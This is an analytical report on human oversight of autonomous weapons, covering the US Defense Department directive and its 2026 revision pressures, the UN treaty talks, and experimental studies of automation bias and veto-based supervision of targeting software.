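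Autonomous weapons normally need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons and some supervised ones are exempt. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the original directive, exempted supervised systems that protect crewed bases and vehicles from attacks too fast or numerous for slower methods. The 2023 version extends the exemption to networked defence and to defending unmanned vehicles and vessels.

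The exemption covers only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment. The earlier version similarly excluded systems that select humans as targets. But restricting the intended targets does little to prevent mistaken identity. The Patriot crew also intended to hit equipment, but its computer had classified an aircraft carrying two people as a missile.

The important gap for supervision is time, because the directive sets no minimum window for a veto and no maximum number of targets per supervisor. It does require an interface that clearly indicates which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform. The 2012 version required only an interface that trained operators could readily understand. The new wording is a sensible safeguard against mode errors, since a supervisor who believes the system needs approval to launch will not hurry to veto.

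### What happens when the link fails

The 2012 directive required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to be designed so that, if the communications link failed or deteriorated, they would not select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. A weapon could still continue towards a target the operator had already selected.

The 2023 version omits this rule, but its definitions keep much of the rule's effect. A drone that picks its own target after losing the link has an autonomous mode, so it does not qualify for the semi-autonomous exemption. It would need senior approval unless another exemption applied. Senior officials could also approve exceptions to the old rule. However, designers now have to work out the requirement from several definitions instead of reading it in one sentence.

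Under another provision, a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the time and area its operators intended must end the engagement or get more input before continuing. A drone that has lost its link can't get more input, so it must end the engagement. This safer-state default applies only when the weapon goes beyond the intended limits, so losing the link does not trigger it while the drone is still within them.

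The rules are harder to apply to unmanned vessels that defend themselves. A supervised weapon on an unmanned boat may qualify for the 2023 exemption because a remote operator can stop it. If jamming cuts the link, the operator can no longer stop the weapon, and it no longer meets the definition that justified the exemption. The directive lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure and requires designers to minimise the consequences, but it has no specific rule on whether the boat should keep firing after losing the link. Continuing would mean firing without a supervisor, but holding fire would give attackers an incentive to jam the boat.

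The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need. A law for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any such waiver.

### Revisions in 2026

Pressure to change the policy grew during 2026. At a Senate hearing in May, Senator Joni Ernst argued that the Pentagon was combining AI-driven targeting with autonomous munitions faster than the directive's drafters had foreseen. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, agreed that the policy needed updating and cited new capabilities, enemy threats and lessons from the war with Iran. Military Times' *Pentagon policy isn’t keeping pace with autonomous weapons, senators argue* (2026) also reports that the administration wanted to raise the budget of the group that develops autonomous weapons from $225 million to $55 billion.

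In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defence secretary, whom the administration calls the Secretary of War, 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a yearly review. The memorandum requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. A system with a supervisor on the loop could meet that definition even if the supervisor approves none of its actions.

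The update was still pending in July. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that the definitions need updating because people cannot agree on what an autonomous weapon is. The 90 days ended in September at the latest, but the Pentagon does not appear to have announced a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is probably still current.

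The Pentagon has already revised a separate document on how US forces choose targets, approving the changes in April without publishing them, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report. The document describes a future shift from humans initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also suggests that the speed of war may require fully autonomous systems, and warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The two statements are compatible if the official was describing current practice and the document future practice, but together they indicate that policy is moving toward greater autonomy.

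Written oversight rules also need people to carry them out. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials from ten Pentagon AI projects, some of them weapons. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, and four said their requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) adds that the office responsible for teaching those principles had filled only three of ten authorised posts by February. Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to estimate how common these problems are, and some were at an early stage.

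### Is there time to wait for a human?

The argument for acting without approval is strongest in missile defence, and a little arithmetic shows why. Let R be the distance at which the radar detects an incoming missile, L the distance by which the interceptor must launch, v the missile's speed and c the time the system needs to classify it. The supervisor then has

Veto window = (R − L) / v − c

If R is 40 km, L is 15 km and c is 10 seconds, a missile at 500 metres per second leaves the supervisor 40 seconds, and one at 1,500 metres per second leaves less than 7. The real difference would be greater, because a faster missile also requires an earlier launch. The pilots in Kenny and Fern's simulation took about 3.5 seconds to accept or reject a prepared manoeuvre, so 7 seconds may be enough to press a button but not to investigate a doubtful track. A system that needs approval does not try to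 stop the missile if the supervisor answers too late.

The same arithmetic supports the opposite side. Suppose 20 missiles arrive together, each with a 40-second window, and a supervisor needs 8 seconds to check one. The supervisor can check five and the system decides the other 15 on its own, so three-quarters of the engagements are supervised only in name. Four supervisors could check all 20 at the slower speed, but none could finish a single check at the higher speed.

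A supervisor who can't examine each target can still stop the whole system. This is valuable if someone reports friendly aircraft in the area, but it also stops interceptors about to hit real missiles. Supervisors may therefore hesitate to stop the system when only one track looks suspicious. The free-flight controllers in Dekker and Woods's study faced a similar dilemma.

When operators have too little time for a real check, people have to exercise most of their control beforehand, by deciding which tracks the system may engage automatically, where and when. In the Tornado case, for example, a tighter definition of an anti-radiation missile might have prevented the error without giving the crew more time. A designer could also allow automatic fire only at objects that move in ways no aircraft can, and require approval for anything that might have people on board.

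Delay can also come from the bureaucracy that supplies the weapons. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a September 2026 order from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth that tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a counter-drone system. The order covers equipment approvals and leaves the rules for using the equipment unchanged, so it is not evidence that operators should have less time to decide on a shot. If an approving office has not answered a request after 30 days, the requester must notify the secretary's front office. An unanswered request is therefore escalated instead of automatically approved, but an operator with 7 seconds to decide does not have the option of escalating.

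### The evidence from Ukraine

For drones, the main argument against waiting is that their links can be jammed. Horowitz argues that the war in Ukraine showed the need for AI-enabled weapons because electronic warfare can disrupt remotely piloted ones. This is plausible, since a drone that needs a continuous link is useless without one. But the evidence is reported battlefield experience, not measurements of how often drones lose their links, how often they then hit the chosen target, or what else they hit.

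Reports of fully autonomous attacks need similar care. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* cites activists who say that forces in a few conflicts have used drones that can strike independently, but not yet on a wide scale. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which draws on Reuters, mentions concern about weapons with autonomous functions in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, and says human oversight of them varies. A report that a drone "used AI" therefore doesn't show whether it chose its own target or followed one that a person had selected.

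Suppose, using invented figures, that jamming cuts the link in 40 of every 100 attacks. If the drones break off, all 40 attacks fail. If they continue, 28 hit the chosen target, ten hit nothing important and two hit something or someone else. By the same reasoning as the earlier threshold for acting on silence, continuing would be worthwhile only if a wrong strike does less than 14 times as much harm as a successful one does good. With six wrong strikes and six harmless misses, that limit would fall below five. Experience of jamming, however widespread, provides only the number of attacks in which the link is cut, so the outcomes of continuing would have to be measured.

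A high success rate against tanks in an open field is also weak evidence of how well attacks would work in a town. The chosen target may look more like its surroundings there, and more people may come near it after the link fails. An armed force could let drones continue only for a short time or within a small area, and make them break off once they reach that limit. This would mean fewer hits, but it would limit how long after the operator's decision a drone could strike.

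### When there is a human but little review

Human approval can also be nominal when no weapon fires automatically. Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026) raises this concern and discusses Lavender and The Gospel, systems that Israel's army reportedly used to help identify targets in Gaza. Those systems supported decisions about targets, unlike weapons that select and attack targets themselves.

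The same distinction applies to the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed an estimated 120 children. Newsweek reported in November that US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, which are failures of intelligence and review. Outlook India reports that Palantir, whose Maven software US forces used for targeting in the war, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. No report describes a weapon that fired because an operator had missed a request, so the strike is not evidence about the safety of fallbacks.

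### The UN talks

No international treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. States have discussed them for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its five protocols cover weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so one government can block a new protocol.

The talks made some progress on 4 September 2026, when the convention's expert group adopted its final report by consensus. The report contains elements that states could use in a future agreement but leaves the agreement's legal form open. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and the campaign Stop Killer Robots, urged governments to spend the next year negotiating a protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons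 and regulate others. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama also proposed negotiations.

The convention's review conference began in Geneva on 16 November and ended early on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate binding rules. The parties agreed to work on a possible accord until 2028 but did not decide whether it would be binding. About 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, Khaama Press reports. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations to start by the end of 2026.

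Ukraine was among the countries that supported a protocol or were willing to accept one, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). This position is compatible with using drones that survive jamming, because a protocol could let a drone continue towards a target its operator chose while restricting drones that choose their own targets.

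Supervised air defence would be harder to classify. Human Rights Watch describes autonomous weapons as selecting and engaging targets based on sensor processing instead of human input, which would cover a missile defence system in automatic mode. To permit such systems under human supervision, negotiators would have to decide whether a veto counts as control when the supervisor has 7 seconds and 20 targets.

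## What human-machine teaming studies show about weapons oversight

A veto over a weapon is useful only if the supervisor can judge the target in the time available. Studies of human-machine teaming have examined how people share such judgements with software, using simulated targets, pictures of aircraft and planning exercises. Most of them test software that gives advice or waits for approval, but in Cummings and Mitchell's veto condition the software fired when a countdown ran out. The other studies provide only indirect evidence about that arrangement.

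### Leaving the trigger to the pilot

Hancock (2013), in *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, gave twelve pilots three tasks at once in a flight simulator. They followed a path drawn in the sky, reset lights and gauges that went out of range, and attacked ground targets. Each target was a cube, a sphere or a pyramid, and each shape required a different weapon. The pilots came from general and commercial aviation and had about 100 to 5,500 flying hours.

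In the manual trials, the pilot did everything. With partial automation, the computer found the target and selected the weapon, but the pilot decided whether to fire. With full automation, the computer also fired. Each automated trial lasted six minutes and had six targets, and the computer chose the wrong weapon for the last one.

Pilots responded to the lights and gauges in 3.28 seconds on average when they kept control of the weapon and in 3.81 seconds when the computer fired. They followed the flight path best with full automation, less well with partial automation and worst with none. (The paper gives average tracking errors of 1.19 for manual control and 1.37 for automation. These figures contradict its own ranking, so they have probably changed places.)

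Hancock suggests that pilots looked away from the centre of the display more freely when no weapon could fire without their consent, whereas they had to monitor the computer when it could fire at any moment. This is plausible, but the experiment did not measure eye movements.

Hancock concludes from performance results that pilots should keep final control of the weapon, but those results are mixed. Full automation was better for flying the aircraft, which pilots treat as their most important job. Both differences between partial and full automation are also weak evidence, because each has a p-value between 0.04 and 0.05 and the analysis included many comparisons. Neither kind of automation significantly changed monitoring speed compared with manual control, and the pilots' workload ratings did not differ between conditions.

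The computer's use of the wrong weapon is a better argument for leaving the trigger to the pilot. After the fully automated trial, the pilots were asked how many targets the computer had destroyed correctly, and only one of the twelve missed the error. By then the computer had already fired, whereas with partial automation a pilot who noticed the same error could refuse to shoot.

Noticing the error was also easier than it would be in service, because Hancock reminded the pilots just before the trial that this question was coming and they had only six targets to remember. With one failure among twelve pilots, the true failure rate under these easier conditions could be anywhere from under 1% to about 38%.

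### Following a wrong recommendation

A pilot who controls the trigger may still fire because the computer suggests it. In 2004, Cummings discussed this problem in work on redirecting Tomahawk missiles in flight, where operators tended to accept the software's recommendation even when it was wrong. Operators were under pressure to accept because the missile burned fuel while they thought. But the software only made recommendations, and no new attack would have followed if an operator did not respond.

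Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn tested reliance on recommendations with a much larger and less specialised group. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) reports their survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Respondents decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary, and could change their answer after a suggestion from an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The suggestion was either right or wrong, and the survey described its source as either well tested or still in training. In a control condition, respondents received no suggestion.

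This design distinguishes respondents who rely on the adviser too much, abandoning a right answer after wrong advice, from those who rely on it too little, keeping a wrong answer despite right advice. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to the algorithm. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among the most knowledgeable.

If that pattern holds for soldiers, a short introduction to AI could make some of them more likely to follow a bad recommendation. But the researchers did not assign knowledge at random, and people who know a lot about AI differ from others in many ways. To show that training changes reliance, an experiment would have to train some operators and not others.

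The error rate was also unlike that of a working weapon. Four of the eight kinds of suggestion were wrong, so if respondents saw each kind equally often, half the advice was bad. That mix is useful for comparing reactions to good and bad advice, but it provides little evidence about how people treat a system that is nearly always right.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) uses a similar aircraft task to compare people at the US Military Academy with the general public. Each respondent classified aircraft in ten scenarios by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. When there was no suggestion, respondents learned that their team could not reach them, and they could not revise their answer. This is a weakness because the control condition cannot show how many people change their minds simply because they get a second look. Including people at the academy makes the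 study more relevant to the military, but future officers are not yet experienced weapon operators.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which participants without operational training had to distinguish enemy combatants from civilians in a visual task, then decide whether to kill. A robot gave its opinion, disagreeing at random. When it disagreed, participants usually reversed both their identification and their decision, and their accuracy fell substantially.

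Changing answers to match the robot can make people less accurate than chance. Suppose a person is right 70% of the time and changes their answer in 60% of disagreements, whether or not their first answer was right. Their accuracy in those cases is then 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6, or 46%, compared with 70% if they ignored the robot and 50% if they tossed a coin.

Changing an answer can still be rational. A person who believed that the robot was right 80% of the time, and that its mistakes were independent of their own, should conclude after a disagreement that the robot had about a 63% chance of being right. The participants may therefore have erred in assuming that the robot was competent, which a record of its past performance might have corrected. In combat, an operator may have no such record for a new system or a new kind of target.

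The robot's appearance had little effect. In their first experiment, Holbrook and colleagues found no difference between a physical robot and one on a screen. In the second, participants trusted the most humanlike robot only modestly more than the least humanlike one. Making a targeting aid look more like a machine would probably not prevent overreliance.

People can be much more sceptical when a machine gives moral advice. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military dilemmas, compared a robot adviser with a human one. Participants often questioned whether a computer could understand morality, and those who agreed with the robot usually gave their own reasons, such as saving more lives. This is consistent with the results of Holbrook and colleagues, since people may trust a machine to recognise a combatant but not to decide whether killing is right. They may also follow its advice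 and then explain the decision as their own, which written comments would not reveal.

The distinction may offer little protection when weapons are involved. An operator who would never let a computer decide whether to kill a civilian could still accept its classification of a civilian as a combatant.

### Four ways of labelling soldiers

Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, in *Teammates Instead of Tools*, compared approval with a veto in a surveillance task. They analysed 41 people, over half of whom had never used a drone, as they supervised four simulated drones searching for soldiers. Each five-minute mission used a different level of automation:

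- In the manual mode, the drones found soldiers and the participant labelled them as friendly, enemy or neutral.
- In the advice mode, the software also suggested a label, but the participant still had to select one.
- In the consent mode, the software selected the label and the participant confirmed or changed it.
- In the veto mode, the software's label took effect at once, and the participant could change it afterwards.

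The drones missed two soldiers in each mission. In every mode except manual, they also mislabeled two of the soldiers they found. Participants knew that the software would be right about 90% of the time. At the end of each mission, they chose a supply convoy route meant to avoid the enemy.

| Measure | Manual | Advice | Consent | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets identified correctly | 84.3% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 88.5% |
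| Workload rating | 61.2 | 60.8 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| Distress score | 10.1 | 10.6 | 7.4 | 8.0 |
| Participants who chose a wrong route | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Participants identified significantly more targets in the consent and veto modes than in the other two modes, and reported less workload and distress. Consent and veto did not differ significantly on any of these three measures. But in the veto mode, participants corrected the fewest wrong labels and found the fewest of the soldiers that the drones had missed.

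Rebensky and colleagues attribute this to complacency, which is plausible because the veto mode moved finished labels to a separate tab, where participants could ignore them. The extra effort of opening that tab could also explain it. In the consent mode, every label appeared in a list of urgent tasks. A veto screen that kept doubtful labels in the urgent list might produce different results.

The veto mode's overall score also makes supervision look better than it was. The drones encountered 26 targets in a mission, missed two and mislabelled two, so the software alone would have got 22 right, or about 85%. If the score is based on all 26 targets, supervision added only about four percentage points.

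The route choices are weaker evidence. Participants made four wrong choices in the manual mode and none with advice, but chance alone would produce a split this uneven about one time in eight. The researchers also excluded six participants with extreme trust ratings or unusual numbers of manually taken pictures. This makes the averages more stable, but it may have removed the people who would trust a weapon too much or too little.

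### Where people improve a planner

The studies of advice mostly test whether people catch a machine's mistakes, but people can also contribute something the machine cannot work out well for itself. Cummings, How and colleagues tested this in *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control* with four simulated vehicles: a helicopter drone, a fixed-wing drone, a boat and an armed aircraft. Together, the vehicles had to search an area, track moving targets and destroy the hostile ones.

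The vehicles divided the work by bidding for tasks. Each vehicle bid its estimate of how much a task would add to the value of its plan, and the highest bidder got the task. Allocating ten tasks among four vehicles this way took less than a second. Planning search routes was harder, because the number of possible routes grows exponentially with their length. The software therefore planned only four waypoints ahead and could miss a promising area further away. The operator could correct this by adding a search task there, which the software then assigned to a vehicle.

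The software offered the operator a better plan every 30, 45 or 120 seconds, in separate ten-minute sessions. The operator could accept it, change it or keep the current plan. For comparison, another operator accepted every proposal and never added a search task.

Operators who worked with the planner and changed about 30% of its proposals found up to 50% more targets than the obedient operator. They also searched up to 30% more of the area, but this advantage disappeared when the software proposed a new plan only every 120 seconds. They did not measurably improve tracking, which the software did successfully 79% to 99% of the time, and they did not destroy more hostile targets. The software was already good at calculating when to revisit a target and where to send the armed aircraft.

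The 50% figure comes from only nine of the 31 participants, those who evaluated new plans when the software prompted them to. The other 22 ignored the prompts or responded only sometimes, and performed significantly worse. The nine played more video games than average, and none had military experience. A commander could not assume that an ordinary crew would improve the planner by as much.

If an operator ignored a proposal, the vehicles continued with the last approved plan, which is a hold default. The excluded participants, who often ignored proposals, had poorer results, which suggests that holding worsens performance when targets keep moving. But these participants chose how to respond, and may have been worse at the task for other reasons.

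The researchers call this a human-on-the-loop experiment, although the operator had to approve every new plan and every weapon launch. The vehicles could search and carry out approved tasks on their own, but they could not attack if the operator did nothing. The experiment therefore supports letting people guide a search, but it did not test whether they can stop an automatic attack.

### The US Air Force's DASH trials

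The US Air Force has run larger trials with serving personnel, the Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Each lasts about two weeks. Software companies build tools for one part of battle management, such as matching weapons to targets, and military crews test them in simulated combat.

The first trial, in April 2025, tested software that identifies which actions are possible and permissible against a target or in support of friendly forces. US and Canadian battle managers worked through a scenario without the software, then a similar one with it. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), the service's own account, reports the results and includes an officer's comment that the software took only a week to code.

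The second trial, in July, required choosing which weapon system should attack a target. *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (Henley, 2025) reports the results. The third, in September, required complete courses of action, including supporting aircraft, fuel and timing. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) gives the official figures.

| Trial | Speed | Number of options | Accuracy |
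|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Decisions seven times faster with the tools | Three times as many valid solutions | Software errors on par with human errors |
| July 2025 | Recommendations in under 10 seconds | 30 times as many as human-only teams | On par with humans |
| September 2025 | Under a minute, compared with about 19 minutes for humans | No comparison given | Best tool 97% viable, humans 48% |

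The gains in speed are large enough that the tools almost certainly saved time, but exactly how much they saved is less certain. In the first trial, the crews always worked without the tools first, so part of the improvement may have come from practice.

Officials gave different figures for the second trial. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* quotes Major General Robert Claude as saying that the software took about eight seconds and the operators 16 minutes, which makes the software 120 times faster. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* quotes the trial's director, Colonel John Ohlund, as saying it was 16 times faster. Claude also said the software produced ten options and the operators three, a far smaller ratio than 30 to one. The officials may have been describing different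 tools or different stages of the task.

More options do not necessarily improve oversight. In the second trial, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions for roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If a battle manager spent five seconds on each solution, checking those for one problem would take 25 minutes, longer than the crew needed to plan without the software. In practice, the tools rank the options and people look only at the top few, so the ranking determines which options they consider.

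Tools that produce more solutions faster can also produce more mistakes. According to the service's account, one correction would have raised a tool's validity from 70% to over 90%. At 70% validity, 1,800 of every 6,000 solutions would be invalid. Claude gave the example of software that chose an infrared weapon without allowing for cloud. He expected that, for the foreseeable future, a person would have to check the options.

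The third trial's accuracy figures look like the best evidence that software can outperform people, though they somewhat favour the software by comparing the best of several tools with typical human performance. If seven equally good tools each produced 30 plans and were right 85% of the time, the best would score about 93% on average through luck. That effect is far too small to explain a gap between 97% and 48%.

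The choice of task explains more of the software's advantage. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), the organisers deliberately gave the crews unfamiliar problems involving ships, space and electronic warfare. Most participants had trained for air operations, and one had only two years' training. They had about 20 pages of background to read beforehand, and many forgot details under pressure, while the software retained all of them. The developers of the best tool had also cleaned up the data and translated the written briefing into a form it could process.

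Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the tools was ready for operational use. Generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps in producing an executable plan. The crews used unclassified approximations of real weapon data, and the people running the simulation introduced weather by hand. These choices are reasonable for a two-week trial, but together they mean 48% is not a good estimate of how experienced crews perform on familiar tasks.

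The most important number for weapons oversight is how often crews approved an invalid option. All three official accounts omit it, along with the number of participants and whether the judges knew which plans came from software. The second trial's researchers did collect data on operators' performance, workload and teamwork, so some of this information may exist. None of the accounts describes an option that took effect because the crew failed to respond.

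### Experiments in 2026

In May 2026, the Air Force combined the three kinds of tool in one exercise, with Space Force personnel working alongside its battle managers. Henley (2026), in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint to ensure mission*, quotes a captain whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier. With the software, the team completed five or six in that time, though a week's practice may explain part of the improvement. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management* reports that analysis of the data was still under way in July and that Ohlund described only initial trends.

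When tools are linked, an error in one becomes an input to the next. If three tools are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right only 73% of the time. A supervisor who sees only the final plan may have no way to tell that the first tool misidentified the target.

In a further trial later in the year, a member of the Space Force led the crew that tested the software. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration in latest DASH* gives no figures for speed or accuracy, but it does report that the scenario included changes to the rules of engagement during the exercise. This is a useful addition because software that has not incorporated a new rule could recommend an attack that is no longer permitted.

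*Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force* (Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot study in which participants flew simulated strike missions in a French Rafale fighter, attacking ground targets, refuelling in the air and avoiding missiles. They flew without assistance, with an autopilot they could switch on, or with an AI that offered to take over the flying. They could accept or reject each offer.

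Participants missed 33% of strikes without assistance, 12.5% with the autopilot and 8.3% with the AI. Their workload ratings fell in the same order. The averages suggest that each condition included only eight flights, perhaps by four people who flew twice. If each flight had three strikes, participants missed eight, three and two out of 24, so the autopilot and AI results would differ by only one strike.

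The order of the flights also favoured the AI. Participants flew first without assistance, then with the autopilot and then with the AI, and repeated the sequence. Only details of the mission such as coordinates and radio frequencies changed between flights, so in each round participants had had the most practice by the time they flew with the AI.

Paul and colleagues say their system could eventually bypass the human when there is too little time for a decision. That would be much closer to a fallback, but none of the three conditions in the pilot study included it.

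### What the software could do without an answer

These studies differ most, for the purposes of weapons oversight, in what happened if the person did nothing.

| Study | Participants | What the software could do without an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Hancock, partial automation | Trained pilots, mostly not military | Select a weapon, but not fire |
| Hancock, full automation | The same pilots | Fire, without asking |
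| *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* | General public | Nothing; it only advised |
| Holbrook and colleagues | People without operational training | Nothing; it only advised |
| Rebensky and colleagues, veto mode | Mostly people with little or no drone experience | Label a soldier, subject to later correction |
| Cummings and colleagues | Volunteers, few of whom cooperated fully | Continue the last approved plan, but not fire |
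| DASH trials | Serving military personnel | Recommend options |

None of these studies tests a missed-input fallback for weapon release. Hancock's full automation fired without asking the pilot first, so there was no request to miss. The veto mode in the surveillance study comes closer because the software's label stood if the participant did nothing. But it had no response window, and a wrong label on a map is easier to correct than a missile launch.

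Serving battle managers were the most relevant participants in these studies, but they tested software that only advised, which is the least relevant default. The veto was tested by people with little drone experience. The DASH trials could narrow this gap fairly easily because the organisers already have trained crews and a way to score plans. They could let the highest-ranked option take effect in the simulation after a deadline and record how many bad options the crew stopped.

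### From the simulator to combat

The automation's error rates in these experiments are much higher than a commander would tolerate from a weapon. This is hard to avoid, because a five-minute session with a system that fails once in 10,000 engagements would almost never contain a failure. But the value of human oversight depends on the error rate, so a benefit measured at one rate may disappear at another.

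Suppose a supervisor corrects 80% of wrong labels but also mistakenly changes 2% of right ones. If one label in 12 is wrong, as in the surveillance study, then among 1,000 labels the supervisor corrects about 67 and spoils about 18, which improves accuracy. If only one in 1,000 is wrong, a supervisor with the same rates corrects at most one and spoils about 20, which reduces accuracy. Oversight may still be worthwhile in the second case if a mistaken veto only delays a shot while a missed error kills someone.

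Real supervisors would probably behave differently. People who rarely see a failure tend to check less, as the students with the life-support system did, so the 80% could fall. They might also interfere less with correct decisions. An experiment with frequent errors cannot show which change would matter more.

Telling participants the error rate also makes an experiment less like combat. Rebensky's participants knew that about one label in ten would be wrong and could decide how carefully to check. A military operator might know how well a system performed in tests but not how well it performs against an enemy who disguises vehicles or jams sensors. In the planner experiment, targets did not try to evade the vehicles, and the vehicles could not be destroyed. An intelligent enemy would look for situations the software handles badly.

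Pilots in Hancock's experiment responded to nearly every light and gauge, so the automation could do little to improve or worsen their performance. The six-minute sessions were also too short to show the decline in attention that appears in longer watches. A supervisor in the fifth hour of a shift would probably be worse at noticing a rare error than laboratory results suggest.

The effect of real danger is harder to predict. A participant who wrongly kills a simulated civilian faces no consequences, which may make it easier to defer to a robot. A soldier might check more carefully because a life depends on it, or less carefully because an incoming missile could kill the whole crew. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado believed they were under attack, a belief that a survey cannot recreate.

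Training could also change the size of these effects. Hancock's experienced pilots showed fewer differences between conditions than undergraduates had in earlier studies, and he warns that some established findings may apply only to novices. Operators also learn over months how a particular system behaves and where it tends to fail.

When a result has a clear mechanism, its direction is more likely to carry over to real operations than its size. A planner that looks only four waypoints ahead will also miss distant opportunities in a real search, and a person who knows the area can point them out. There is less reason to expect a 50% improvement. Similarly, a supervisor who notices a mistake a second after a weapon has fired is too late to prevent the shot, whatever their training.
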